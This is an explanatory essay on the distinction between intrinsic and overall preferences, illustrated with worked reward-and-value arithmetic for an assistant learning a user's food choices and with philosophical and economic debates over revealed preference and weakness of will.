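# Intrinsic and overall preferences in deciding what an agent should pursue

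## Liking an activity and preferring the future it leads to

A preference is someone's ranking of one thing above another. "Alice prefers vegetables to ice cream" can mean that Alice likes vegetables better, or that she would rather have them, all things considered, because of what she thinks they will do for her. The second can be true even if she dislikes the taste. The two rankings usually agree, but when they don't, anyone who wants to act on Alice's preferences needs to know which one the sentence describes.

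*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, a machine learning paper by Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), describes Alice, whose AI assistant learns her likes and dislikes by observing her choices. Given a choice between ice cream and vegetables, she takes the vegetables. She may not like sweet food, or she may want to be healthy and believe that vegetables will help.

If Alice liked the vegetables better, she would have an *intrinsic preference* for them. An intrinsic preference is a preference for one activity or state over another for its own sake, apart from its consequences. If she chose them for her health despite the taste, she would show an *overall preference*, which ranks one option above another by taking into account everything she expects to follow from it. A related, older distinction is between an end, which a person wants for itself, and a means, which she wants for what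 it brings about. If Alice eats vegetables for her health, they are a means.

Eating ice cream always has consequences. One way to set them aside is to imagine two futures that are identical, including in Alice's health, except that she eats ice cream tonight in one and vegetables in the other. The future she would rather have shows which dish she prefers intrinsically. Von Wright (1972) used a similar comparison in *The logic of preference reconsidered*. He called a preference between two states "holistic" when it holds between any two possible worlds that differ only in those states. Ordinary liking can't meet that condition, since Alice may stop wanting ice cream when she has a toothache, but holding everything else fixed is the right method.

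The word "intrinsic" can mean two things. *A Distinction in Value* (Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen, 1999) separates the value a thing has because of its internal properties from the value it has as an end, for its own sake. A woman may treasure her grandfather's watch for its own sake but not care about an identical watch from a shop. Her attachment depends on the watch's history, which is not an internal property, yet she does not want the watch as a means to anything. Her preference is intrinsic in the sense used here, which contrasts with wanting something for its results.

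### Adding enjoyment to expectation

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act so as to collect reward, has a compact way of writing down how the two kinds of preference fit together:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ·E[V(s′)]

- s is the situation Alice is in, and a is the action she is considering.
- r(s,a) is the reward: a number for how good that action is in itself, in that situation.
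- s′ is the situation she will be in afterwards.
- V(s′) is the value of that later situation, meaning how much reward she can expect from there on.
- E stands for expectation. Alice does not know exactly what will follow, so she averages over the possibilities, weighting each by how likely she thinks it is.
- γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of each further step into the future.
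- Q(s,a) is the total.

Comparing two actions by r gives Alice's intrinsic preference between them, and comparing them by Q gives her overall preference. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, model human choices with a similar sum: the reward over a stretch of events plus the value the person attaches to the state where it ends. They do not assume that the person's estimate of value is accurate. Likewise, in the example that follows, V represents what Alice believes about her future, which may be wrong.

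Suppose Alice's enjoyment is 5 for ice cream and 2 for vegetables, and she expects a later value of 20 after ice cream and 25 after vegetables. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the total is 5 + 0.9 × 20 = 23 for ice cream and 2 + 0.9 × 25 = 24.5 for vegetables. Alice therefore prefers vegetables overall, although she likes ice cream more.

V is made up of later rewards, so it is the same kind of good as r. If Alice expects each day from tomorrow on to be worth 2, and each day counts nine tenths as much as the one before, V is 2 + 1.8 + 1.62 and so on, which approaches 20. If each day is worth 2.5, the sum approaches 25. The health benefit is thus half a point a day, which is a lot for one dinner but keeps the arithmetic simple. Those half points come from things Alice likes for their own sake, such as climbing the stairs without getting out of breath. Her overall preference for vegetables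 therefore consists only of intrinsic preferences, beliefs about what leads to what, and a discount rate.

Now suppose Alice reads that the vegetables do nothing for her health and comes to expect 20 after either dish. Ice cream still totals 23, but vegetables drop to 20, so she chooses the ice cream. Her tastes have not changed, though someone who saw only her choices might well conclude that she had come to like sweets more.

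Bob's enjoyment is 5 for vegetables and 2 for ice cream, and he expects the future to be worth 20 after either. He chooses the vegetables because he enjoys them more, whereas Alice initially chose them for the future she expected to follow.

| | Enjoyment now | Later value expected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice, ice cream | 5 | 20 | 23 |
| Alice, vegetables | 2 | 25 | 24.5 |
| Alice without the health belief, ice cream | 5 | 20 | 23 |
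| Alice without the health belief, vegetables | 2 | 20 | 20 |
| Bob, ice cream | 2 | 20 | 20 |
| Bob, vegetables | 5 | 20 | 23 |

Alice and Bob make the same choice tonight, but different things would change their minds. The article that sent Alice back to ice cream would not change Bob's choice, because he never expected a benefit. If a head cold made both foods tasteless, enjoyment would be 0 for either dish. Alice would still choose vegetables, by 22.5 to 18, but Bob would be indifferent, with 18 on each side.

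Choices differ in how much of the total comes from each part. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts choosing between two candies, where a person may simply prefer eating one to eating the other, with choosing a higher education, which depends on what she believes the education will bring about and how she evaluates those consequences. Marklund and Van Roy describe a chess player whose sole goal is to win and who often chooses lines of play that capture the opponent's queen. The capture has no reward of its own, so the player prefers it only because of V and would not prefer it in a position where taking the queen lost the game.

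### Three other distinctions

People often confuse the distinction between intrinsic and overall preferences with other distinctions, such as that between stated and revealed preferences, which is about evidence. An observer infers stated preferences from what someone says and revealed preferences from what she chooses. Alice can state both an intrinsic preference ("I like ice cream better") and an overall one ("I'd rather have the vegetables tonight") without contradicting herself. Her choice of vegetables is evidence of her overall preference, but doesn't by itself show which food she likes more. But choices can be good evidence of taste when the options have equal consequences. If Alice picks chocolate ice cream over vanilla from the same maker, at the same price and with the same sugar, she very probably likes chocolate more.

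Whether a preference is selfish or altruistic depends on whose good is at issue, not on whether the preference is intrinsic or overall. A father may want his daughter to be happy for its own sake, which is an intrinsic preference and an altruistic one. A businessman who gives to a hospital to see his name on the wall has an overall preference for giving that is entirely selfish. Alice's rewards are enjoyments only to keep the example simple, and the definition of r does not restrict it to pleasure or to Alice's own good.

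Whether a preference is intrinsic or overall does not depend on how far ahead it looks, though this is easy to miss in Alice's case because the pleasure comes tonight and the health comes later. Someone can want a forest to be standing in two hundred years for its own sake, and someone else can take an aspirin purely as a means and benefit within the hour. An overall preference can also give the future less weight, as an impatient person's does. Suppose Alice has a discount factor of 0.8, while her tastes and her beliefs about each day stay the same. The 2 a day that follows ice cream is now worth 10 in total, and the 2.5 a day that follows vegetables is worth 12.5. Ice cream therefore comes to 5 + 0.8 × 10 = 13 and vegetables to 2 + 0.8 × 12.5 = 12. She now prefers ice cream overall, even though she has still counted every consequence she foresees.

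### Where the words come from

The Finnish philosopher von Wright distinguished intrinsic from extrinsic preference in *The Logic of Preference* (1963), one of the first books to give preference a formal logic. An extrinsic preference has a further reason behind it, as when somebody prefers a food for its effect on their health. *Von Wright's "The Logic of Preference" revisited* (2010) says the book raised the subject of reasons for preference without exploring it thoroughly, and builds a logic to do so. Von Wright returned to preference in 1972, remarking that logicians had reached little consensus on its basic laws, apparently because there were several concepts of preference to disentangle. In a passage quoted in Mulligan's *Is preference primitive?*, he asks what a person is doing when he prefers apples to pears, and offers "perhaps he likes the taste of apples better" as one of many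 possible answers.

Extrinsic preference is the natural opposite of intrinsic preference, but it is not the same as overall preference. Alice extrinsically prefers vegetables by 22.5 to 18 on health grounds, and intrinsically prefers ice cream by 5 to 2 on taste. Her overall preference takes both into account.

For most of the nineteenth century, economists explained choices by the pleasure people expected from them, and a preference for X over Y just meant that X gave more pleasure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) credits Irving Fisher in 1892 and Vilfredo Pareto in 1909 with making people's rankings the basic notion instead. Pareto argued that nobody had an accurate way to measure amounts of pleasure, so social scientists should settle for the order in which people rank things. Economists then had no need to ask what lay behind a ranking, though it usually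 depends on a person's other preferences and aims. In the encyclopedia's example, whether a person prefers a batch of wood to a crate of bricks depends on whether she wants to keep warm, build a shelter or carve a sculpture.

The formula above requires amounts as well as an order. To work out which food Alice prefers overall, we have to know how much more she likes ice cream and how much better a future she expects from vegetables, on a common scale. Frank Ramsey in the 1920s, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, showed how to derive such amounts from a person's preferences among gambles, and decision theory has used them ever since. The theory also needs some distinction between ends and means. The philosopher Christoph Lumer observes in Fehige and Wessels's collection *Preferences* (1998) that theories of rational decision normally calculate from a set of "basic" preferences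 and leave out the others. He complains that hardly anyone discusses which preferences should count as basic. His own conditions admit only intrinsic ones.

Hausman (2012), in *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare*, uses "overall" in a narrower sense than it has here. For him, an overall evaluation covers most of what matters to a person and competes with other considerations, such as duty, while a *total* comparative evaluation covers everything. Fanciullo, in *On Sense and Preference*, repeats Hausman's example of Jill, who drinks water at dinner because she promised her husband that she would stay sober. We can say that she preferred wine but kept her promise, which describes her "overall" preference in Hausman's sense, or that she preferred water given the promise, which describes her "total" preference. Hausman rejects the view that preferences are nothing more than choices, and he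 thinks economists actually rely on the concept of total evaluation.

From here on, "overall preference" means what Hausman calls total comparative evaluation, which takes Jill's promise into account. If she minds breaking her word, drinking the wine has a lower reward. If she expects a quarrel afterwards, the rest of the evening has a lower value. Either effect lowers Q for drinking the wine, and Jill prefers water overall.

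Fanciullo objects that Hausman never makes clear which considerations the narrower sense omits. He instead distinguishes "genuine" preferences, which reflect what attracts or repels a person, from "behavioral" ones, which reflect everything that disposes her to act, including whatever gets her to a dentist she loathes visiting. In the formula, the dentist appointment has a very low r and a high V. But genuine preference is not quite the same as intrinsic preference, because people can be thrilled by something that is only a means. For example, a job interview can excite someone who would see no point in it without the job. It is fair to question how cleanly liking can be separated from expectation in an actual mind, and the numbers above depend on the assumption that it can be.

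### Serving Alice and serving Bob

Marklund and colleagues use the example of Alice to ask what her assistant should do next. If she enjoys ice cream but eats vegetables for her health, the assistant should look for healthier ice cream. If she enjoys the vegetables, as Bob does, it should cook them more often.

If Alice enjoyed a new ice cream at 5 and believed it was as good for her as vegetables, it would total 5 + 0.9 × 25 = 27.5, more than anything on tonight's menu. Bob would gain nothing from the new recipe. He enjoys ice cream at 2 and expects a future worth 20 whatever he eats, so both the new and the old ice cream score 20 for him, while vegetables score 23. An assistant that mistook Alice's preferences for Bob's would keep bringing her vegetables. She would keep choosing them over ordinary ice cream, and every dinner would score 3 points less than the new ice cream would have.

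## When the two cannot be cleanly separated

The calculation for Alice started with a number for how much she enjoys each dish, apart from its consequences. That number seems easy enough to give for ice cream, but it is harder for a friendship, a career or a game of chess. If we can't separate how much someone likes these things from what they expect to follow from them, we need to know how much of the distinction between intrinsic and overall preferences still holds.

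### The isolation test

One way to find out what somebody wants for its own sake is to imagine it without everything else. The philosopher G. E. Moore made this into a method in *Principia Ethica* (1903). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) explains that he asked which things we would judge to be good if they existed by themselves. In the chapter *The Ideal*, he answered that the best things by far are the pleasures of human company and the enjoyment of beautiful objects. He thought this so obvious that it might look like a platitude.

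It is hard to evaluate an ice cream that is the only thing in the universe. The American philosopher Roderick Chisholm first tried to base a definition on Moore's version, but critics found faults in the details. He then asked what attitude would be fitting towards a thing if we contemplated it without reference to its circumstances or consequences. Alice's test is less demanding than either because nothing has to exist alone, and she only compares two futures that differ in what she eats tonight.

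To run the test properly, she has to do it more than once. First she imagines that she will be in good health whatever she eats, and picks a dinner. Then she imagines poor health either way, and picks again. If she takes the ice cream both times, her preference for it does not depend on what it does to her health. If she takes it only once, she prefers some combination of food and health, and we can't yet call that a preference for the food.

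Some activities are hard to judge with their consequences held equal, because those consequences are part of what the activities are. Suppose Alice is wondering whether to apologise to her brother. Holding the consequences equal means imagining that she and her brother will each feel the same afterwards whether or not she apologises. The apology is then only a few words spoken to him, and it would be odd to infer her view of apologies from her view of saying those words.

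Even when the comparison makes sense, the answer may not be stable. Moore, who invented the method, used as his leading example a beautiful world with no minds in it, which he claimed would be better than an ugly one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* reports that later in the same book he gave beauty on its own little value and perhaps none, and that by 1912 he was implicitly denying it any. Alice's hesitation is therefore understandable.

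She may also have no ranking to find. Mulligan points out that if pleasure and displeasure were the only feelings, it would be easy to work out a person's preferences from how strong those feelings were. But if she admires one person enormously and adores another a little, that may not settle which of them she prefers, because admiration and adoration differ in kind.

Asking people which option they prefer can create a preference they didn't have before. In *Constructive Alignment*, a paper about how AI systems shape what people want, Kanwal and Tran (2026) review research showing that people often come to value an option more after choosing it and less after rejecting it, mostly when their initial preferences were weak or uncertain. If Alice had no preference between two imaginary dinners, she might form one by picking between them.

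So for some pairs of activities there is no intrinsic preference to discover, at least not yet. This limits the test, but it still works in clear cases. A more serious worry is that even clear intrinsic preferences might not add up to the overall ones.

### Lives that get better and lives that get worse

Moore's *principle of organic unities* is that a whole may be worth more or less than the sum of what its parts would be worth on their own. Suppose that admiring a beautiful landscape is worth a, whether the landscape is real or imagined, and that a landscape nobody sees is worth b, which may be zero. Moore thought that when somebody admires a real landscape that causes her admiration, the result is worth a + b + c, where the extra c belongs to the whole rather than to either part.

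The same thing can happen over time. Suppose two lives each have four stages, worth 2, 4, 6 and 8 in the first and 8, 6, 4 and 2 in the second. Both add up to 20, but many people would rather live the first. With a discount factor of 0.9 per stage, as in the additive formula, the totals become 16.3 for the improving life and 18.1 for the declining one, so the life these people prefer now has the lower total.

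The scores are supposed to include the effects of memory. Someone whose life is getting worse remembers better days, which might spoil what she has left, and a defender of the sum might suspect that the scores leave this out. If she still prefers the improving life with those effects counted, the order itself matters to her.

The better reply is to include the order of the stages in the score, adding a point for each stage that is better than the one before and subtracting a point for each that is worse. The improving life then scores 23 and the declining one 17, or 18.7 and 15.7 with the discount. The formula allows this because the situation s can include a person's past as well as her present surroundings.

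This lets us keep the sum, but it also shows how freely we can construct it. Instead of awarding one point at each improvement, we could award all three at the end, as a verdict on the life as a whole. Each life's total stays the same, though with discounting the final award has to be a little larger. So we can't tell from someone's preference between the two lives which set of scores is right.

We can reassign Moore's c in the same way. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, we could say that admiration becomes worth a + c when its object is real, and assign no extra value to the whole. Moore could not accept this, because he held that a thing's intrinsic value depends only on its internal properties, so joining a larger whole could never change it. Anyone who doesn't hold this view can assign the extra value to either the admiration or the whole and get the same total.

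Where we assign the extra value can affect how we ought to feel. Moore believed that punishing a vicious person makes the situation better on the whole. If the extra value belongs to the combination of vice and punishment, the pain is still bad, and we can be glad of the justice and sorry about the suffering. If it belongs to the pain, the pain has become good and we should simply be pleased about it, which seems wrong. This is a reason to prefer one account of value over another, but it doesn't change how anyone should rank the outcomes.

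Another difficulty is deciding which parts to count. Suppose a whole has three independent parts worth 10, 20 and 30, so it should be worth 60. Each pair of parts is also a part of the whole, and the pairs are worth 30, 40 and 50. Adding those in gives 180. Fred Feldman and Michael Zimmerman, who defend summation, avoid this double counting by adding up only "basic" values. Feldman requires that no organic unity can defeat a basic value, so admiring a real landscape might have to count as a single item.

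That works, but the items have to get bigger each time we find another organic unity. In the end, the only safe item might be an entire life, which would leave a sum with one term. That sum would be accurate, but it wouldn't show what a single part of the life, such as tonight's dinner, contributes.

### A frying pan worth having for its own sake

People can want a thing for its own sake because of its history, as with the grandfather's watch or Shelly Kagan's example of the pen Abraham Lincoln used to sign the Emancipation Proclamation. The isolation test still works in both cases, since we can hold the future equal without changing the past.

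Christine Korsgaard suggests that people value some things, such as a gorgeously enamelled frying pan, for their own sakes, but on condition that they are useful. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen call cases like this "somewhat paradoxical", because the pan's value for its own sake rests partly on its value as a means. If we imagine the pan with no uses, it may lose its appeal. We would then wrongly conclude that the cook wanted it only for cooking.

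The philosopher W. D. Ross held that only facts have ultimate value. On his view, the fact that a particular pan plays a certain role in somebody's life is valuable, rather than the pan itself. The pan's usefulness is part of that fact, so nothing outside the fact is needed to explain the fact's value.

Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen think this gets the explanation backwards. If it is good that an untouched wilderness exists, surely that is because the wilderness is valuable. They also doubt that we could say which fact is supposed to be good. When admirers of Princess Diana treasure one of her dresses, it is unclear whether they think the world is better because the dress exists, or only that it should go on existing, or that nobody should deliberately destroy it. They argue that treasuring a dress is a response to the dress and can't be reduced to preferring one state of affairs to another.

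This argument is persuasive about value but matters less for preferences, because the same authors find it plausible that preferring an apple to an orange is preferring to have or eat the apple. Mulligan would resist even that. Someone may explain that she would rather live in Sweden than in France because she prefers Sweden, so that her preference between the countries explains her preference about where to live. But she still has to act on her preference between the countries by living somewhere, and the isolation test can compare living in Sweden with living in France.

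In the frying pan case, we should compare two kitchens that use different pans, one enamelled and one plain, to make the same meals with the same effort. If the cook would rather have the kitchen with the enamelled pan, she wants something besides the meals. This holds even if her preference would disappear if neither pan were ever used. Alice's liking for ice cream disappears when she has a toothache, but we don't conclude that she likes ice cream only as a means.

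### Playing to win for the sake of playing

The chess player described earlier cared only about winning, but Clara plays because she loves a hard fight. During the game she badly wants to win, but she would be annoyed if her opponent let her win, and she would turn down an offer to record a win without playing. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls this *striving play*, in which the player takes up the goal of winning for the sake of the struggle. He calls playing for the sake of the win *achievement play*.

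Clara seems to have means and ends the wrong way round. Suppose that the next morning she would score a hard game at 7 if she won it and 6 if she lost it, but an easy win at only 2. Winning adds one point to a hard game, and the fight itself accounts for most of the rest. Yet she can't pursue the fight directly, because if she passes up a checkmate to make the game last longer, she has stopped playing seriously and the fight is over. So she aims every move at winning. Someone who studied only her moves would conclude that she cared only about winning, and might find her weaker opponents, even though she values easy wins less than hard losses.

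Clara makes two kinds of decision. On Thursday afternoon she decides whom to play. If we hold the rest of her life equal and ask which evening she would rather have, she prefers the hard loss to the easy win by 6 to 2. At the board she decides how to move, and by then she has made winning matter to her for its own sake. If we ask her again during the game, she may well give a different answer. Both answers are right because they concern different decisions.

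The American philosopher John Dewey would not have been surprised by this. He held that an end in one context is a means in another, so it is a mistake to look for a timeless list of ends. Clara's example supports his objection to such a list, but it is no reason to drop the distinction within a single decision, where what she is aiming at still differs from what she would put up with to get it.

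### The gym under two descriptions

A person may be unmoved by the thought of going to the gym but motivated by the thought of going to the gym to get ripped, even though the room and the exercises are the same. If people are attracted to activities only as they think of them, and can think of one activity in many ways, then how much she likes the gym may have a different answer for each way she thinks of it.

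Habit makes the distinction even harder to draw. Someone who started taking out her phone to read messages may, a few months later, take it out for no particular reason. The appeal of the messages has spread to the act of taking out the phone, and she might be unable to say whether she now wants to do that for its own sake.

In the gym example, at least, the two thoughts are easy to tell apart because only one mentions a consequence. We can ask whether she would still want the hour of exercise if she would be just as muscular without it. If she wouldn't, the longer description was more appealing because of V, the value she expects later, and not because the gym had become more fun. Sometimes a description does change the activity, as when a runner has a worse run because she thinks of it as a punishment. Then the thought is part of what happens on the run and belongs in r, the reward.

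Descriptions that carry the same information are harder to deal with. Kanwal and Tran cite Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's finding that people favour a medical treatment more when they hear its results as survival rates than as mortality rates, although the probabilities are identical. The consequences don't differ here, so there is nothing to hold equal. The best we can do is show the patient both descriptions and see whether she settles on one ranking. If she keeps switching, she has no settled preference about the treatment.

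Framing effects are as much a problem for overall preferences as for intrinsic ones. A patient chooses a treatment almost entirely for its consequences, yet her choice still changes when the same outcomes are described differently. Framing effects are therefore a reason to be careful about attributing any preference to anyone, but they don't particularly undermine the distinction between intrinsic and overall preferences.

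### Sorting preferences into layers

Kanwal and Tran think it a mistake to treat a person's preferences as a single thing. They divide them into four layers, which exist side by side and can pull in different directions:

- Short-term wants are immediate desires for comfort, pleasure or relief.
- Instrumental goals concern actions as means to some result.
- Identity covers lasting commitments, including a person's preferences about which of her own motives should guide her.
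- Values are abstract and persistent, such as security, achievement and benevolence.

Alice wants ice cream now, eats vegetables to be healthy, and may think of herself as someone who takes care of her body. This describes many real dinner choices better than adding a value for taste to a value for effects. It explains how she can be torn, and why her reasons for choosing vegetables may go beyond their taste and effects.

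But dividing preferences into layers mostly gives the difficulties above new names. The layers differ in how long a preference lasts and how abstract it is, and a preference in any layer except the instrumental one could be for something wanted for its own sake. We could classify the wish for an improving life under identity or values, but we would still have to decide how much it counts against the quality of each stage. Clara's case fits badly because people in the instrumental layer judge actions by how well they serve a goal, while she judges the goal by the kind of evening it gives her. Kanwal and Tran cite research showing that people represent the same action at different levels of abstraction, which confirms the difficulty in the gym case but doesn't resolve it.

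The research they cite on goals is more helpful. It shows that people often keep the same goal but change how they pursue it when circumstances change. This is some evidence that the difference between means and ends shows up in behavior, and it suggests a simple check. If the shop runs out of vegetables, we would expect Alice to look for another healthy food, and Bob, who eats vegetables because he enjoys them, to look for something that tastes similar.

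### Two preferences without a unique sum

That check doesn't require anyone to divide a total into liking and expectation, and in fact both preferences can be perfectly clear when no such division exists. Suppose Alice looks back on a treat with more pleasure if her health has held up. She gives these values to four complete futures, with everything she cares about included:

| | Good health afterwards | Poor health afterwards |
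|---|---|---|
| Ice cream tonight | 30 | 21 |
| Vegetables tonight | 27 | 20 |

Ice cream scores 3 points higher when her health is good and 1 point higher when it is poor. Because the gap depends on her health, we can't get all four entries by adding a score for the dish to a separate score for her health. She still prefers ice cream intrinsically, because in good health or poor, she would rather have it as long as her health is the same whichever dish she eats.

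Now suppose she thinks vegetables give her a 90% chance of good health and ice cream only a 30% chance. The vegetables are worth 0.9 × 27 + 0.1 × 20 = 26.3 and the ice cream is worth 0.3 × 30 + 0.7 × 21 = 23.7, so she prefers vegetables overall. An ice cream as healthy as the vegetables would be worth 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 21 = 29.1, so her assistant should still look for one.

The assistant can't record that Alice likes ice cream 3 points more than vegetables and use that figure everywhere, because it would be 2 points too high whenever her health was poor. If vegetables had scored higher in one column and ice cream in the other, the assistant would have to record both facts, because which dish she prefers for its own sake would depend on how healthy she was going to be.

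## What a choice reveals, and why the dispute over revealed preference persists

Alice's assistant learned about her by watching what she chose, and economists have long studied people in much the same way. Many economists trust people's choices more than their words as a guide to what they prefer. Critics reply that people often choose things they don't like. Some of this dispute comes from confusing intrinsic preferences with overall ones, but some of it would continue even if everyone kept the two apart.

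### Samuelson's programme

By the 1930s, economists mostly explained people's purchases by how people ranked the available goods. They represented a ranking by *utility*, a number that is higher for options the person ranks higher. The economist Paul Samuelson objected that nobody could observe the ranking or the numbers. In 1938 he proposed to build the theory of demand on choices alone, which would remove "the last vestiges of the utility analysis".

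Samuelson's main assumption was that people choose consistently. If Alice takes one basket of goods when she could have had another, she must not take the other when she could have had the first. Suppose ice cream costs £2 a tub and vegetables cost £1 a bag. Alice spends £10 on two tubs and six bags, although four tubs and two bags would have cost the same. The next week ice cream goes up to £3 a tub, and she spends £14 on four tubs and two bags, although her old basket would have cost only £12. She has now chosen each basket over the other, which breaks the rule economists call the *weak axiom of revealed preference*.

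Samuelson derived much of the older theory of demand from this rule, and Hendrik Houthakker derived the rest in 1950 by also ruling out longer circles, such as choosing A over B, B over C and C over A. Anyone who avoids these circles buys exactly what she would buy if she were following a ranking. In 1967 Sydney Afriat showed how to construct a utility function from a finite list of purchases. Beck (2024) recounts in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* how a programme meant to eliminate preferences and utility ended up giving economists tools for deriving them from choices.

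It is uncertain whether Samuelson himself meant to replace preferences with choices. Guala (2019), in *Preferences: Neither Behavioural nor Mental*, notes that some historians doubt it, and that the phrase "revealed preference" doesn't appear in Samuelson's 1938 paper.

### Three claims under one name

People who argue about revealed preference are often arguing about different things. Beck separates three of them:

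- The research method tests choices for consistency and uses them to predict other choices.
- The claim about evidence is that economists should learn about preferences only from choices.
- The claim about what preferences are is that a preference, as economists use the word, is nothing more than a pattern in what someone chooses.

An economist can use the method and reject both claims, just as a doctor can rely on a thermometer without thinking that it gives the only evidence of illness or that an illness is nothing more than a temperature reading.

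The claim about evidence looks too strict, since we can also ask people what they want, and psychologists and neuroscientists have other methods. It would be easier to defend if the claim about the nature of preferences, that a preference is only a pattern of choice, were true. Asking someone about her feelings would then be at best a roundabout way of finding out what she would choose.

That claim is narrower than it sounds. In Beck's example, an economist who tells a waiter that she prefers red wine to white is describing her attitude to the two wines. She can still use "prefer" at work as shorthand for what people choose. Guala adds that many economists believe only that preferences show up in behavior. This view treats choices as evidence of preferences but leaves open what preferences are.

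### The New Yorkers and the smoker

In *Are wireheads happy?*, the blogger Yvain paraphrases from memory an argument by the economist Steven Landsburg. In a poll, two out of three New Yorkers said they would rather live somewhere else, given the choice. Landsburg argued that all of them had the choice and none had left, so the proper conclusion was that two out of three New Yorkers lie in polls.

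Suppose Dana would enjoy living in a small town in Maine more than living in New York, but she stays in New York because no employer in Maine would pay her nearly as much and she wants to retire early. A critic of revealed preference says that her staying doesn't show that she likes New York. A defender says it shows that she ranks New York first once she has counted everything, including her salary. They are both right, because the critic is talking about her intrinsic preference and the defender is talking about her overall preference.

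Dana need not have lied to the pollster either, because he didn't say what he meant by "given the choice." If he meant a choice in which she keeps her salary, she would rather live in Maine. If he meant the choice she actually has, she would rather stay.

Some people do say false things about their tastes. Stafford, in *The Surprising Deceptions of Individual Choice*, imagines a man who talks at length about his love of classical music while his Spotify account shows 847 hours of Taylor Swift in the past year. He could play a symphony as easily as a pop song, and it is hard to think of a later benefit that would keep him listening to songs he didn't like. His choice is therefore good evidence of an intrinsic preference, and better evidence than what he says.

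A less simple case is Peter, who smokes and says he wants to quit. Suppose a month of smoking is worth 2 to him and a month as a settled non-smoker would be worth 2.6, but the month in which he gives up would be miserable, worth −6. With a discount factor of 0.9 per month, a future of smoking is worth 20 and a future without cigarettes is worth 26. If he goes on smoking, his total is 2 + 0.9 × 20 = 20. If he quits now, it is −6 + 0.9 × 26 = 17.4.

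Peter is telling the truth when he says he would rather be a non-smoker. The critic is right that Peter doesn't prefer a smoker's life, even though he smokes, but the defender is also right that he ranks smoking first once he counts the month of withdrawal. If a nicotine patch improved that month from −6 to −3, quitting would total 20.4, and he would quit. His ranking doesn't settle whether getting what he ranks first makes him better off.

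So the distinction between intrinsic and overall preferences can settle the argument about Dana and about Peter, because both know their options, have true beliefs about them, and do what they think best. Many people don't meet all of these conditions.

### Mistakes about the options

In an example Beck takes from the philosopher Johanna Thoma, Sam eats a whole spoonful of wasabi because she thinks it is avocado. She doesn't like wasabi, and she doesn't rank eating it first overall. She ranks eating avocado first, so anyone who predicted from her behavior that she would order more wasabi would be wrong. Distinguishing intrinsic from overall preferences can't correct this mistake, because Sam had neither kind of preference for wasabi.

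If the vegetables do nothing for Alice's health, her mistake is milder. Her choice still shows her overall preference, but not what she would choose if she knew the facts.

People can also be wrong about which options they have. In Guala's example, Tony prefers Pizza Vesuvio to Pizza Bella Napoli, but he believes Vesuvio is closed tonight, so he goes to Bella Napoli. Vincent goes there too, because he prefers it. If Tony is mistaken and Vesuvio is open, an observer sees two men choose the same restaurant from the same two options. Yet Tony may well prefer Vesuvio, both for its pizza and overall.

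The same thing happens when someone has never heard of an option. Perhaps a firm in Maine would match Dana's salary, but she doesn't know it exists. We can infer from her staying in New York how she ranks it against the places she has considered, but not how she ranks it against the job in Maine.

### When people act against their own judgement

Ray also smokes and says he wants to quit. Unlike Peter, he has taken the month of withdrawal into account and still thinks quitting would be better. Then he lights another cigarette. Philosophers call this failure to do what one judges best *weakness of will*.

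Ray says that he prefers quitting overall, so we can't reconcile his statement with his behavior by treating it as a remark about what he enjoys. The defender says that his smoking shows the opposite overall preference. Ostapiuk (2022), in *Weakness of will. The limitations of revealed preference theory*, argues that economists who follow Samuelson can't allow for a case like this, because they assume from the start that people choose what they want most and so must conclude that Ray wanted whatever he does.

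A defender can answer that Ray wants to quit at breakfast and wants to smoke at eleven. On this account, he never acts against his preference, because his preference changes. Thoma describes a similar case in *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality* (2017). At the start of her coffee break, a woman prefers watching one episode of a television show to watching none, and prefers watching none to watching two. After the first episode, she prefers to watch another. When the break is over, she returns to her original ranking and wishes she had stopped at one.

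If she foresees all this and always acts on the preference she has at the time, she won't turn the television on. She knows that one episode would lead to two, and at the start she would rather watch none than two. Yet following her preferences leaves her with no episodes, even though at every point in the afternoon she prefers one episode to none and could have had just one by resisting the second.

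We could explain the same viewing by saying that the viewer's preferences change twice, or that she wants throughout to stop after one episode but fails to. Thoma favours an account on which a person's preferences at a given moment can misrepresent what she is really aiming at. Thoma is also one of the main defenders of revealed preference, but her view that preferences are patterns of choice does not commit her to thinking that people always choose what they most want.

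The economist Thomas Schelling drew attention to people who restrict their own future choices. For example, a man who expects to drink at a party asks a friend not to give him his car keys, whatever he says later. If he then asks for the keys, his two choices conflict. An economist who looks only at choices can see the conflict but can't tell which choice to respect.

Schelling is not sure that the calmer choice should win. He describes a film scene in which Captain Ahab, who has lost his leg, begs the blacksmith not to burn the wound closed. The crew hold him down, and afterwards he seems glad to be alive. Schelling points out that Ahab is no longer in pain by then, so his gratitude doesn't show that living was worth the agony. He concludes that he does not know how to weigh Ahab's plea against his later gratitude.

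Ostapiuk thinks that we can do better by separating desires from intentions, the commitments that people form by reasoning about what to do. On his account, Ray's intention to quit, rather than his craving, shows what he really wants. This sounds right for Ray, who has thought the matter through. But someone else might intend to quit because his wife nags him, or because he doesn't know how bad the withdrawal will be, and then his intention would be no better a guide to what he really wants than his smoking.

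The economist Bryan Caplan takes the opposite side. He argues that if an alcoholic would stop drinking at gunpoint, he was able to stop all along, and his drinking is a matter of preference. This test does separate alcoholism from Parkinson's disease, since no threat can stop a patient's hands from shaking, and it shows that Ray could quit. But a weak-willed person can also do otherwise, which is how weakness differs from compulsion. Ray's ability to quit at gunpoint is therefore compatible with his believing, before he was threatened, that he ought to.

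Some evidence from animals suggests that wanting something and liking it can occur separately. Yvain describes a University of Michigan study in which researchers disabled what they took to be separate "wanting" and "liking" circuits in rats' brains. They used lip-licking as a sign of enjoyment. Rats without the liking circuit ate as much of a favourite food as before but didn't lick their lips. Rats without the wanting circuit seemed to enjoy the food but made little effort to get it. Yvain thinks something similar happens when he eats Pringles. After the first one, he badly wants a second, although he thinks they taste no better than before.

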